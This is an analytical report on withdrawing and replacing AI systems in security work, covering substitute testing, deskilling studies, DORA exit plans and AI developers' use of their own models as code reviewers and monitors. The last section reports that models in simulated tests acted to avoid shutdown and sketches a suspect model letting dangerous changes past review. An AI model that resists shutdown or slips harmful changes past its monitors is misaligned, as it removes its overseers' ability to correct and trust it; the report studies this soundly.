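An agent also has to follow its instructions when someone pressures it to break them. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) tested this with three models. Gemma followed its instructions 97.1 percent of the time and GLM 93.8 percent. With that 3.3-point gap, an operator who moved from Gemma to GLM would see failures more than double, from 2.9 to 6.2 percent. The true gap could be anywhere from under 1 point to about 6. None of these prompt experiments took place in a security role, so they are better evidence that results vary than of how much a particular agency would lose.

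### Testing a substitute before it takes over

An operator should start testing a substitute while the old system is still running. The test needs a fixed set of past cases with known answers, which *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) suggests compiling from critical uses. The operator runs both models on these cases, each with the prompts it will actually use, and stores the old model's answers, because they can't be collected once it is retired. Running the old model twice is also worthwhile, since a language model may answer the same case differently the second time, and that variation could be mistaken for an effect of the replacement.

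The set has to include enough cases of each kind of attack. If the new model flips a share p of the cases of one kind, the chance that n cases reveal no flip is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 cases and a true flip rate of 10 percent, that chance is 4 percent. A clean result on 30 cases therefore rules out only flip rates above roughly 10 percent, and ruling out rates above 1 percent takes about 300 cases. Few agencies have recorded 300 examples of a rare attack. The studies above give strong evidence that comparing individual cases reveals mistakes that don't show up in averages, but the comparison works best for common attacks.

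Running the two systems in parallel adds current cases, most of which have no known answer. Analysts can read every case on which the systems disagree. In the worked example, they would find the 70 attacks that only the new detector catches and the 30 that only the old one catches, but not the 30 that both miss. If they act on an alert from either detector, they stop 970 attacks before doing any checks of their own, but they also get the false alarms from both.

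There is less evidence for running the old and new models in parallel. Sheng and Lu came closest to testing this when they sent the 10 percent of questions that looked riskiest back to the old model. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one trial, stayed the same in another, and fell by 0.3 points in a third. They chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so an operator would probably do somewhat worse. The better reason to keep the old system for a while is that staff can return to it if the new one fails, as the Pentagon's users presumably could.

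Somebody then has to review every flip, including those on cases that look easy. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but little better than chance on one set of programming problems. Reviewers should group the flips by kind, decide which kinds the organisation can tolerate, and tell the staff what to start checking again. Bansal's game is good evidence that unfamiliar mistakes hurt a team. Warning the staff would plausibly prevent most of that harm, but this is an inference.

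Past cases are also attacks on the old system, whereas a real attacker will study the new one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that an updated model can be fooled by manipulated inputs that the previous version resisted. The operator therefore needs testers who can attack the replacement and adapt their methods until an attack succeeds. In the worked example, a tester who found the weakness to stolen passwords could succeed every time, even though the flip rate was only 3 percent. There is good evidence that such weaknesses appear after updates, but much less on how many of them a given amount of testing will find.

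## Experiments on what people can do once the AI is gone

An operator that withdraws an AI system without a tested substitute has to rely on people. The Pentagon's users had to learn how new models behaved, but they never had to work without one. Staff who have to work without AI may have lost the skill to do so, and those hired since it was introduced may never have learned. Even a fully skilled team may be too small for the current workload.

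### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of the problem comes from industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Something unusual is normally wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than before, despite having had little chance to practise for months or years.

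Skills fade in several ways. An experienced operator moves a chemical process smoothly to a new level, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. People also remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by trying things and seeing what happens.

Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a sudden failure leaves no time for that. Similarly, a security analyst called back to read raw alerts might not know that engineers are rebuilding a server this week, which would explain its strange behaviour.

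Watching the machine does not keep people ready to take over from it. According to Bainbridge, even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's paper reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of their first operators, who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The paper supports its argument with examples, not an experiment, and some of it fits security work poorly, since reading alerts requires no delicate hand control. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument on doctors, programmers and students, but hardly at all on security staff.

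### Do experienced people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, they switched it on for some days and off for others.

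*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

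The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths. The increase came mostly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The workload and the mix of patients changed within weeks of the AI's arrival, and the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

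With the AI switched on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the original 28.4 percent. This adds to the doubt, because the rate should have risen if the patients were comparable and the AI helped. Reliance on the AI could have made the doctors less careful even while it was running, but different patients or a heavier workload would also lower detection both with and without the AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

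Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The difference matters a lot for a fallback, because people can probably start searching carefully again soon after they learn that the AI is gone for good, while a lost skill takes retraining. The Polish doctors never had to get used to working without the AI, because they kept getting it back.

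A Norwegian trial came closer to a real withdrawal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, before they had an AI system, while they used it and after it was removed. They recorded how often each group found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
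|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than at the start, but the trial could have missed a modest loss. Given the margin of error, the experienced group's rate after removal could be anywhere from about 23 to 31 percent. A fall of 2 to 5 points would therefore fit both studies, although they counted different growths.

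The Norwegian result deserves more weight than the Polish one because the researchers planned the comparison in advance and took the AI away completely. Neither study was randomised, and everyone in the Norwegian one went through the phases in the same order. The Polish team has since called its own work "hypothesis-generating" in a published reply to critical letters. Experienced people may well lose a little ability, but neither study suggests they become unable to do the work. Both studies concern doctors who look for shapes on a screen, with no opponent trying to hide the shapes, and neither followed people who had relied on AI for years.

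### Do newcomers ever learn it?

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes using a skill that a person already has from forming a new one. A security team moves from the first situation to the second as the analysts who learned to work by hand leave. If 15 percent of analysts leave each year, only 44 percent of that original group remain after five years (0.85⁵ = 0.44). An operator whose staff cope with a practice withdrawal in the first year has therefore learned little about how their successors would cope.

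The Norwegian trial provides weak evidence of the problem. Its inexperienced doctors had well over a year more practice by the last phase, but they did no better than in the first phase after the results were adjusted for differences between patients. The AI may have slowed their learning, or they may already have been about as good as they would get. The evidence is weak because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

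In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant, which was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI to test how well they had learned the ideas they had just used.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percent of the available points, though the paper gives 17 percent. If the AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise about once in 100 such experiments. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 people in the other group did not.

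The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which people have to do when an automated system fails. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical AI user ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned how the library works by fixing those errors themselves.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The four who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better or keener programmers may have chosen to ask about concepts. Participants received a flat fee for a session of about an hour and were told to work fast, so they may have taken less care to learn the library than an employee who needed it the next month.

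The sources found for this subject include no direct replication, but a related experiment had a similar result. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a small web game with either an AI agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users built better games but understood their own code much less well. When they then had to extend that code without the agent, they did slightly better than the chatbot's users, but only because they began with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

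*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found, by contrast, that students learned more with AI. About half of 211 undergraduates were allowed to use it while learning an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Those students scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI, from a base of 56.3 percent, and still scored 5.1 points higher a week later. Students mostly asked the AI to explain things. Those who had it write for them produced slightly better essays at first, but lost that advantage once they had to write alone.

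The most likely reason for the conflict is that AI harms learning when it does people's thinking for them and can help when it explains. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports that, in trials with 1,222 people, those who had used AI did worse and gave up more often once they no longer had it. According to Fan, the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found the same pattern in an experiment with logic puzzles.

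In most of these studies people chose how to use the AI, so the cause of the results is uncertain. Fan describes an exception, a trial by Bastani and others with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. An ordinary chatbot improved their practice work by 48 percent but lowered their later exam scores by 17 percent. A version that gave hints improved practice work by 127 percent and did not detectably lower exam scores. This is good evidence that a tool's design can prevent much of the harm, at least in a classroom.

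### What is known about security analysts

There is little direct evidence on security staff. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that helps analysts sort emails reported as phishing (attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or money). Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it, and their verdicts were 77 percent more accurate. They also spent 53 percent more time on malicious emails and did not simply approve the agent's verdicts.

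Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and these results don't show what the same analysts could do after losing it. But the comparison group offers some evidence about withdrawal. If a team has adjusted its staffing to the best result, losing the agent would cut its output to about 15 percent of its previous level (1 ÷ 6.5), even if nobody had forgotten anything.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a more cautious design. Its researchers worked inside a security operations centre, the office where analysts watch an organisation's networks. Their AI companion gathered evidence about an alert from several systems and drafted a report, but the analyst made the decision. For the final four months of the study, they offered it only to analysts who already had good experience. That protects newcomers from coming to rely on it for a while. The experienced analysts kept practising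 the decision but did less of the searching, and they would need both skills if the AI failed.

To measure deskilling in such a centre, researchers could copy the Norwegian trial by testing analysts on past cases before the AI arrives and again, with the AI switched off, after a year of using it. They would also need to test recruits who have only ever worked with the AI. Until somebody does this, forecasts that security teams will lose their skills, including those from consultancies, are guesses.

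### Why a skilled team can still fail

The number of analysts needed to read every alert is

analysts = alerts per day × minutes per alert ÷ minutes in a working day.

The invented defence centre described earlier receives 4,000 alerts a day. Each analyst can read 80 in an eight-hour day, or one every six minutes, so the centre would need 50 analysts to read them all. Six minutes may be optimistic. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) puts the first assessment of an incident at 10 to 30 minutes, although an incident is usually more serious than a single alert. If each alert took that long, the centre would need between 83 and 250 analysts. It has twelve, counting the eight it could call back, and even at six minutes per alert they could read only 960 a day, or 24 percent.

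The table below is based entirely on invented figures. It compares analysts who recognise 90 percent of the attacks they read about with out-of-practice analysts who recognise 72 percent, a relative loss of a fifth, which is about the size of the fall in Poland. The table also shows the effect of an old rule-based filter that is crude but puts 70 percent of the attacks among its 960 highest-ranked alerts.

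| Share of all attacks caught | In practice | Out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve analysts read alerts at random | 22% | 17% |
| Twelve analysts read the filter's top 960 | 63% | 50% |
| Fifty analysts read everything | 90% | 72% |

A working filter adds 33 points even when analysts are out of practice, while perfect training without the filter adds only 5. The centre should therefore keep the old filter up to date before it spends much on retraining, and it will get the most from training once the filter works. However, an attacker who knows the filter's rules can try to keep an attack among the 3,040 alerts that nobody reads.

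Overloaded analysts will choose which alerts to ignore even if nobody plans it. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes analysts switching off whole categories of alert or skimming by a tool's severity scores, which leaves gaps for skilled attackers. Its figures for how many alerts real centres receive come from industry reports, so the size of the overload is less certain than its effects. A centre could instead plan to reduce the work, for instance by watching only its most important networks until a replacement for the AI is ready.

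### Keeping people in practice

The most obvious remedy is for staff to work regularly without the AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend scheduling periods of this in routine work or in simulation. The invented centre has time for a little of it. If each of its four analysts practised for half a day every two weeks, they could still handle 304 alerts a day, just above the 300 that the AI passes them.

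The Polish study does not support this remedy, though, because its doctors were already doing nearly half their examinations (648 of 1,382) without AI in the months when detection fell. Either this unaided work failed to prevent a loss of skill, or the fall in detection did not reflect one. Practice with feedback might work better than simply switching the AI off.

An analyst could judge each alert before seeing the AI's answer. This gives the feedback that Bainbridge considered necessary for learning, while the network keeps its normal protection. The practice set should include some of the 3,700 alerts a day that the AI does not pass on, because analysts would have to read these if the AI failed. The exercise mostly requires time, and it might also reveal attacks that the AI has missed.

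Rotation would keep the reserve usable. If each of the eight reassigned analysts returned for one week in ten, their new departments would lose 0.8 of a full-time employee in total. In return, the centre would have twelve people, instead of four, who know the current networks. None of the experiments above tested rotation, so its benefit is an inference from Bainbridge's point about knowing the current state of the plant.

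Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator where that is impractical. A security team can replay old attacks quite cheaply. But nobody can simulate a fault or an attack they have not thought of, so the training has to teach general ways of investigating. The cost of training may be hardest to justify when a system rarely fails, even though the people who work with it get the least practice and need training most.

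Aviation regulators have faced this problem for longer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues cite research in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual skills. That research is evidence of the problem, but showing that the advice works would require comparing pilots who follow it with pilots who do not. Flying by hand also adds to the crew's workload, and simulator hours are expensive.

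The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars for about a decade, then resumed around 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. The lessons take up training time, and the method needs a clear sky and is much less precise than satellite navigation. Passing a course does not show that a tired crew could navigate this way years later. An unannounced exercise with satellite navigation switched off would be a better test.

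Both of these fallbacks have an advantage over alert-reading because the amount of work stays the same. A navigator who loses the satellites still has one ship to locate, and a pilot who loses the autopilot still has one aircraft to fly. In the defence centre, the work grew more than fourfold after the AI arrived, so the same kind of training could preserve the analysts' skill but could not enable them to cover all of that work without the AI.

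An operator can delay recruits' access to the AI or give them a version that offers hints. Either option makes recruits slower in their first months, when they are already the slowest people on the team. Bastani's trial is the best support for the hints, though it took place in mathematics classes. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, which would show an operator whether its practice sessions were working before it had to depend on them.

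## Rules that require an exit plan: the EU's DORA and others

Since 17 January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and insurers to plan for losing a technology supplier even when that supplier is working well. They therefore have to plan their exits earlier than the American agencies that removed Kaspersky's software did.

DORA covers twenty kinds of financial firm, including payment companies and trading venues. It leaves defence and national security to the member states, so it does not apply to France's DGSI. The law regulates digital services in general, including an AI model that a bank rents. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, confirmed this in non-binding guidance around the start of 2026. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) explains that firms should bring AI systems, and language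 models in particular, under their existing rules for governance, testing and suppliers. The guidance covers an AI system from the sourcing of its data to its retirement, according to GRC Report's *BaFin Issues New Guidance on ICT Risks in the Use of AI*.

### What a financial firm has to prepare

The strictest duties apply to "critical or important" functions, meaning those whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law. Screening payments for fraud would probably qualify, but a chatbot that gives branch opening hours would not.

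Before signing a contract for such a function, the firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier, and whether it already relies on that supplier, or a closely connected one, for other critical work. DORA calls this danger concentration risk. The firm must weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using several suppliers, but it may still sign with a supplier it cannot replace.

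The contract must let the firm leave if the supplier seriously breaks the law or the agreement, if the supplier's security proves weak, if circumstances change in a way that could affect the service, or if supervisors can no longer oversee the firm properly. It must also provide for the return of data in an easily accessible format. Such a clause would have helped the New York police when they left Palantir. The clause covers the data the firm processes but does not mention what the supplier's model has learned from them. For critical functions, the contract must include an adequate transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves.

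The exit plan must allow the firm to leave its supplier without disrupting its business, breaching regulations or giving its clients a worse service. The firm must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and the data to another supplier or back in-house, and have contingency measures ready. *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), from the software vendor Orbiq, cites a more detailed EU regulation as requiring a separate plan for each contract.

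Plans must also be "sufficiently tested", in proportion to the firm's size and risks, but the law does not define a sufficient test. One bank might switch its live payments to the substitute for a day while another discusses its plan in an hour-long meeting, and both could report that they had tested their plans.

### A bank's fraud detector

Suppose a bank handles 2 million card payments a day, of which 500 are fraudulent. A supplier's AI model scores every payment, and the bank holds the 2,000 riskiest until staff have checked them with the customer. Those 2,000 include 450 of the frauds, or 90 percent. With the same number of checks, the bank's old rule-based filter would find only 250. If the average fraud is €200, the 200 extra frauds missed would cost another €40,000 for each day on the old filter.

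The bank's exit plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the bank decides |
|---|---|
| Reasons for an orderly exit | The supplier announces the model's retirement, seriously breaches the contract, or catches less than 85 percent of fraud for a month |
| Reasons for an emergency switch | No scores arrive for ten minutes, a government orders the supplier to stop, or somebody has tampered with the model |
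| Data and records to export | Payments with their scores and outcomes, staff decisions, alarm thresholds, lists of exceptions, and the model version behind each score |
| Substitute | A second supplier's detector, already connected and checked for security, with the old filter as a stopgap |
| Parallel running | 90 days |
| Tests | A yearly trial import of the exported records, and two unannounced switches to the old filter |
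| Who decides | The duty manager can switch to the fallback, the chief risk officer can end the contract, and the board approves the plan |

The ten-minute limit follows from the volume of payments. Almost 14,000 payments would go unscored in that time, three or four of them fraudulent. Letting these payments through costs less than freezing every customer's card, so the bank should let this system fail open for a few minutes. The bank could not safely do this for a week, because criminals would notice.

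The outcomes are the most important records because a new detector can learn from six years of confirmed frauds, while the old model's scores are of little use without them. The bank should therefore keep its own copy from the start and load an export into the second supplier's system every year to check that the format works.

During parallel running, the new detector scores every payment while the old one still decides which to hold. This works better for fraud detection than for intrusion detection because customers complain about payments they did not make, so the bank learns of many frauds that both systems missed. The complaints take time to arrive, so the 90 days consist of 60 days of payments and another 30 for customers to check their statements.

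Sixty days would yield about 30,000 frauds, which is plenty for comparing the two detectors on the common kinds. A kind that makes up one fraud in a thousand would yield only 30 cases, too few for a reliable comparison, so the bank should add past examples of the rare kinds.

An unannounced test costs little. If the bank disconnects the AI for half an hour on an ordinary weekday, the old filter should let through about €830 of additional fraud. The bank learns whether the filter starts, whether its rules are up to date and whether the staff on duty know what to do. A test this short does not show how the staff would cope for a month, or how quickly criminals would adapt to the filter.

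DORA makes the firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk, but a board cannot convene in the middle of the night, so the duty manager needs advance permission to switch to the fallback. Ending the contract can wait for a senior decision. The bank must also inform its supervisor of any planned contract for a critical function, including the one with the substitute provider.

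A contractual guarantee of a six-month transition would protect the bank if the supplier retired the model or the two had a dispute. It would not have helped on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic had to disable its newest models, because a supplier cannot promise to disobey its own government. The bank would then depend on its contingency measures. It would lose an extra €120,000 to fraud if the second detector took over after three days, or €7.2 million if it first had to find a supplier and took 180 days.

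### What supervisors have found

Banks still had many contracts to fix when the new regime began. In early 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reported that more than 10 percent of contracts for critical functions broke the existing rules. Banks had not audited 60 percent of those contracts in the previous three years.

The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that at the end of 2023, banks considered 82 percent of the critical functions they had outsourced to external suppliers difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Of those, 95 percent would also be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. So for about 78 percent of all critical functions outsourced to external suppliers, both options would be difficult or impossible.

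The banks supplied these ratings themselves, and the ratings cover all outsourcing, of which computing services make up about half by cost. The figures also combine "difficult" with "impossible". This is a serious limitation here because an exit plan can help a lot if a bank would need a difficult year to replace a supplier, but a bank with no possible substitute can only plan to do the work less well.

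There is much less evidence on the plans themselves. Schmeisser (2026), in *The First Year of DORA*, reports BaFin's findings that many contracts with technology suppliers have no exit plan, but gives no percentage. Some of these contracts may not need one, since DORA requires exit plans only for critical or important functions.

Accounts conflict on which contracts lack an exit plan. Schmeisser writes that a plan is least likely where the service is easy to replace, while Friedrich, in *The DORA Register of Information at BaFin*, reports the opposite. Either is believable, because a bank may not bother to plan for a service it could replace in a week, and may not know what to write about one it could not replace at all. Lacking a plan for an irreplaceable service would be much more dangerous. Both accounts are second-hand and come from companies that sell help with DORA, so the question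 remains open.

The published findings also omit how many exit plans firms have tested. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, found that testing under DORA is generally not intensive or frequent enough, and it lists exit strategies among the areas that need work. Krüsemann and Görnert (2026) write in *DORA* that auditors commonly criticise firms for keeping incomplete records of technology services, for not assessing concentration, and for being unable, or not convincingly able, to leave or replace a supplier. They add that exit rules under the earlier German regime were often abstract, and that firms now have to make them concrete and test them.

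These consultants also have services to sell, but the supervisors' own remarks are consistent with their claims. The ECB (2026) reported in March that some banks were behind on renegotiating contracts and on continuity planning, and that it would check their progress through on-site inspections. According to Management Solutions, it also intends to examine how well prepared banks are for cloud disruptions. Those inspections could produce the missing count if the inspectors ask each bank whether it has a plan and when it last carried it out.

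### When there is nobody to switch to

A bank can have an excellent exit plan but no suitable alternative to switch to. The Dutch markets authority (AFM) and central bank (DNB) examined this problem in 2025 in *Digital dependence of the financial sector*, which includes AI model providers among the suppliers to which firms are outsourcing more of their technology. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *AFM and DNB report on digital dependency in the financial sector*, firms have exit plans, but often no European alternative is as good, and the firms consider returning to their own data centres unrealistic.

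Banks rely on a small number of suppliers, many of them foreign. Large euro-area banks spend half of their outsourcing budget for critical functions on 30 external providers, and the share of critical technology contracts with external providers outside the EU rose from 22 to 27 percent in the ECB's data. A plan that replaces one American supplier with another protects a bank against a bankruptcy or technical failure, but much less against an order from the US government.

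Exit plans can also fail when many firms need to use them at once. A second supplier may be able to take on one bank within a month, but not a hundred banks that lose the same service on the same day. No bank can discover this by testing its own plan. Supervisors can at least look for this risk, because every firm must keep a register of its technology contracts and make it available to them.

The supervisors respond that they will monitor the suppliers directly. Kocatepe (2025), writing from inside BaFin, explains the reasoning in *Not every concentration is a risk*. A supplier that served every financial firm in Europe would still not count as critical if many others could easily take over its work. The danger comes from dependence, which is particularly common with software that a supplier has configured for one customer. Large banks often protect themselves by buying the same service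 from several suppliers, but they have to monitor and integrate each one. For a small firm, this can cost more than outsourcing saved.

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities identify critical suppliers by first selecting those that support critical functions at 10 percent or more of the firms in each category, where those firms hold a similar share of the category's assets. They also consider how many systemically important firms rely on the supplier. They then check whether at least 10 percent of firms would have no alternative with enough capacity, or would find it extremely difficult to switch. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list on 18 November 2025.

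The list, which supervisors update every year, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Bloomberg, SAP and several consultancies and data-centre operators. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it, but supervisors can still oversee some of the risk from AI models through the cloud companies that sell access to them.

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each company. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes, such as making it easier for customers to move their data and applications. If a company refuses to cooperate with an inspection or a request for information, the overseer can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for at most six months. The maximum total is about half a percent of a year's turnover.

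These fines do not apply to a company that rejects a recommendation and explains why. The overseer can publicly name a company whose explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend the service or end their contracts. This sanction works only if the banks can manage without the supplier, so oversight that is supposed to compensate for a lack of exit options partly depends on them. DORA seems to allow for this difficulty, since it requires supervisors to consider whether a suspension would endanger a bank's operations and to give the bank enough time to carry out its exit plan.

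The Dutch supervisors also want a stronger European technology sector. That would address the shortage itself, but it will take years, and no bank can achieve it through an exit plan.

The objection is therefore right about replacement, but an exit plan can still be useful. In the example above, a bank with no second supplier can still stop half of the fraud with its old filter, provided somebody has maintained the filter's rules and tested switching to it. Such a bank needs a fallback more than banks that can replace their supplier.

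### What other rules demand

The EU's Data Act puts the duty on the supplier. Since 12 September 2025 it has given cloud customers a right to switch. The contract may require no more than two months' notice, and the move should then normally take at most 30 days. If the supplier shows that this is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months. The customer may also extend the period once, as the bank above would need to do for its 90 days of parallel running. From 12 January 2027 suppliers may no longer charge for switching. The Act does not require the customer to have another supplier ready.

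The EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people in charge can interrupt them, with a stop button or something similar, and bring them to a halt in a safe state. A system can meet this requirement even if stopping it ends the protection it provided. For example, a face-matching system that stops cleanly meets it even if the police then have no other way to search their photographs.

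Under the original timetable, the stop requirement would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which would end by December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification. The Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, so the stop requirement probably would not apply to the bank's detector.

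In the United States, NIST's voluntary framework comes closer to DORA in scope. It recommends decommissioning AI systems safely and without creating new risks, in addition to assigning responsibility for switching off a system and considering alternatives without AI, as described earlier. The White House budget office's April 2025 guidance on buying AI, which is binding on civilian agencies, tells them to protect themselves against lock-in, for example through contract terms on moving data and models and on passing the supplier's knowledge to the agency. The guidance does not apply to national security systems, where the Pentagon had the most trouble replacing Claude. The purchasing law that the Pentagon used to exclude Anthropic lets the government remove a supplier without having a substitute ready.

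| Rule | Ability to stop or leave | Substitute | Test of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Required in contracts | Firms must identify alternatives for critical functions | Required, with no fixed standard |
| Data Act | Customers have a right to switch | Left to the customer, with help from the old supplier | Not required |
| AI Act | Required for high-risk systems | Not required | Not required |
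| NIST framework | Recommended | Recommended | No specific test |
| US purchasing guidance, 2025 | Addressed through contract terms | Made easier by portable data and models | No specific test |

Only DORA requires all three, and it applies to financial firms. An army or intelligence service that wants the same protection has to write these requirements into its own contracts and do its own testing of the exit plan.

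## AI developers that rely on their own models for security

An AI developer that guards its computers with its own model has no outside supplier to lose and can run the model for as long as it likes. If it stops trusting the model, though, it may struggle to replace it, because the obvious substitutes are other models it trained in much the same way. One argument about catastrophic risk is that a developer in this position could come to depend so heavily on an AI defence that it would keep using it despite good reason to think it unsafe.

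### What the models do for their developers

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that entered the company's production systems (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its programming tool, Claude Code. The Decoder reports that managers put the figure above 90 percent if it includes scripts and experiments. In January, the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, wrote on X that the company-wide share was "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). The figure for production code is more useful here because that code runs the company's systems.

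The models also do research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company also kept a stronger model, called Model 2, for internal use. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent.

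AI developers use their own models for several security tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company uses its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it trains and tests AI. Automated reviewers examine changes to infrastructure code before engineers merge them, and automated monitors read records of AI agents' actions inside the company. In its April risk update, Anthropic listed AI-assisted code review among the measures that can block a harmful action. Anthropic also uses classifiers to check customers' requests for misuse. At OpenAI, one model can review another's risky actions before they run.

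These facts show heavy use, but not necessarily dependence. Better evidence of dependence is that Anthropic's engineers were each shipping about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If the company lost its AI reviewers and people went back to reading code at the 2024 rate, they could check roughly an eighth of it. The company would have to merge far less code or merge most of it unread. The hypothetical defence centre had the same problem with its alerts.

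### Why a distrusted defence might stay switched on

Suppose a developer's model reviews every change to the company's code, searches its systems for weaknesses and watches for intruders. Engineers then find signs that the model has let some dangerous changes through. If they switch it off, the company loses code review and intrusion monitoring just when an intruder may already be inside its systems. A related model could take over, but it may have the same fault. Somebody also has to recheck everything the suspect model approved over the past year. With attackers still using AI and competitors still building it, the managers may well decide to leave the model running and monitor it more closely.

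In some simulated tests, models from several developers have also acted to avoid being shut down, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues recall.

The managers' choice depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that the model really is unsafe, H the harm it would do in that case if it stayed, and C the cost of withdrawing it. Managers who compare only these costs keep the model when

pH < C, or p < C/H.

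Suppose a developer puts the harm from keeping an unsafe model at 100 and the loss from withdrawing the model at 10. It would withdraw the model once it thought the model more than 10 percent likely to be unsafe. If growing dependence raised the loss to 60, the developer could think the model 55 percent likely to be unsafe and still keep it. These numbers are invented, and the possible harm would probably grow too, since a model with more access can do more damage. Growing dependence therefore makes a developer less willing to withdraw a model only if the loss from withdrawal grows faster than the possible harm.

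However, a company does not bear all of the harm. If it expects to bear only half, it will act as if H were 50. With C at 60, it would then never withdraw the model, even if it were certain of the fault.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and others, argues that companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI takes over that work through many individually reasonable decisions, the paper argues, people lose influence and find the change harder to reverse. This can happen even if no AI system malfunctions.

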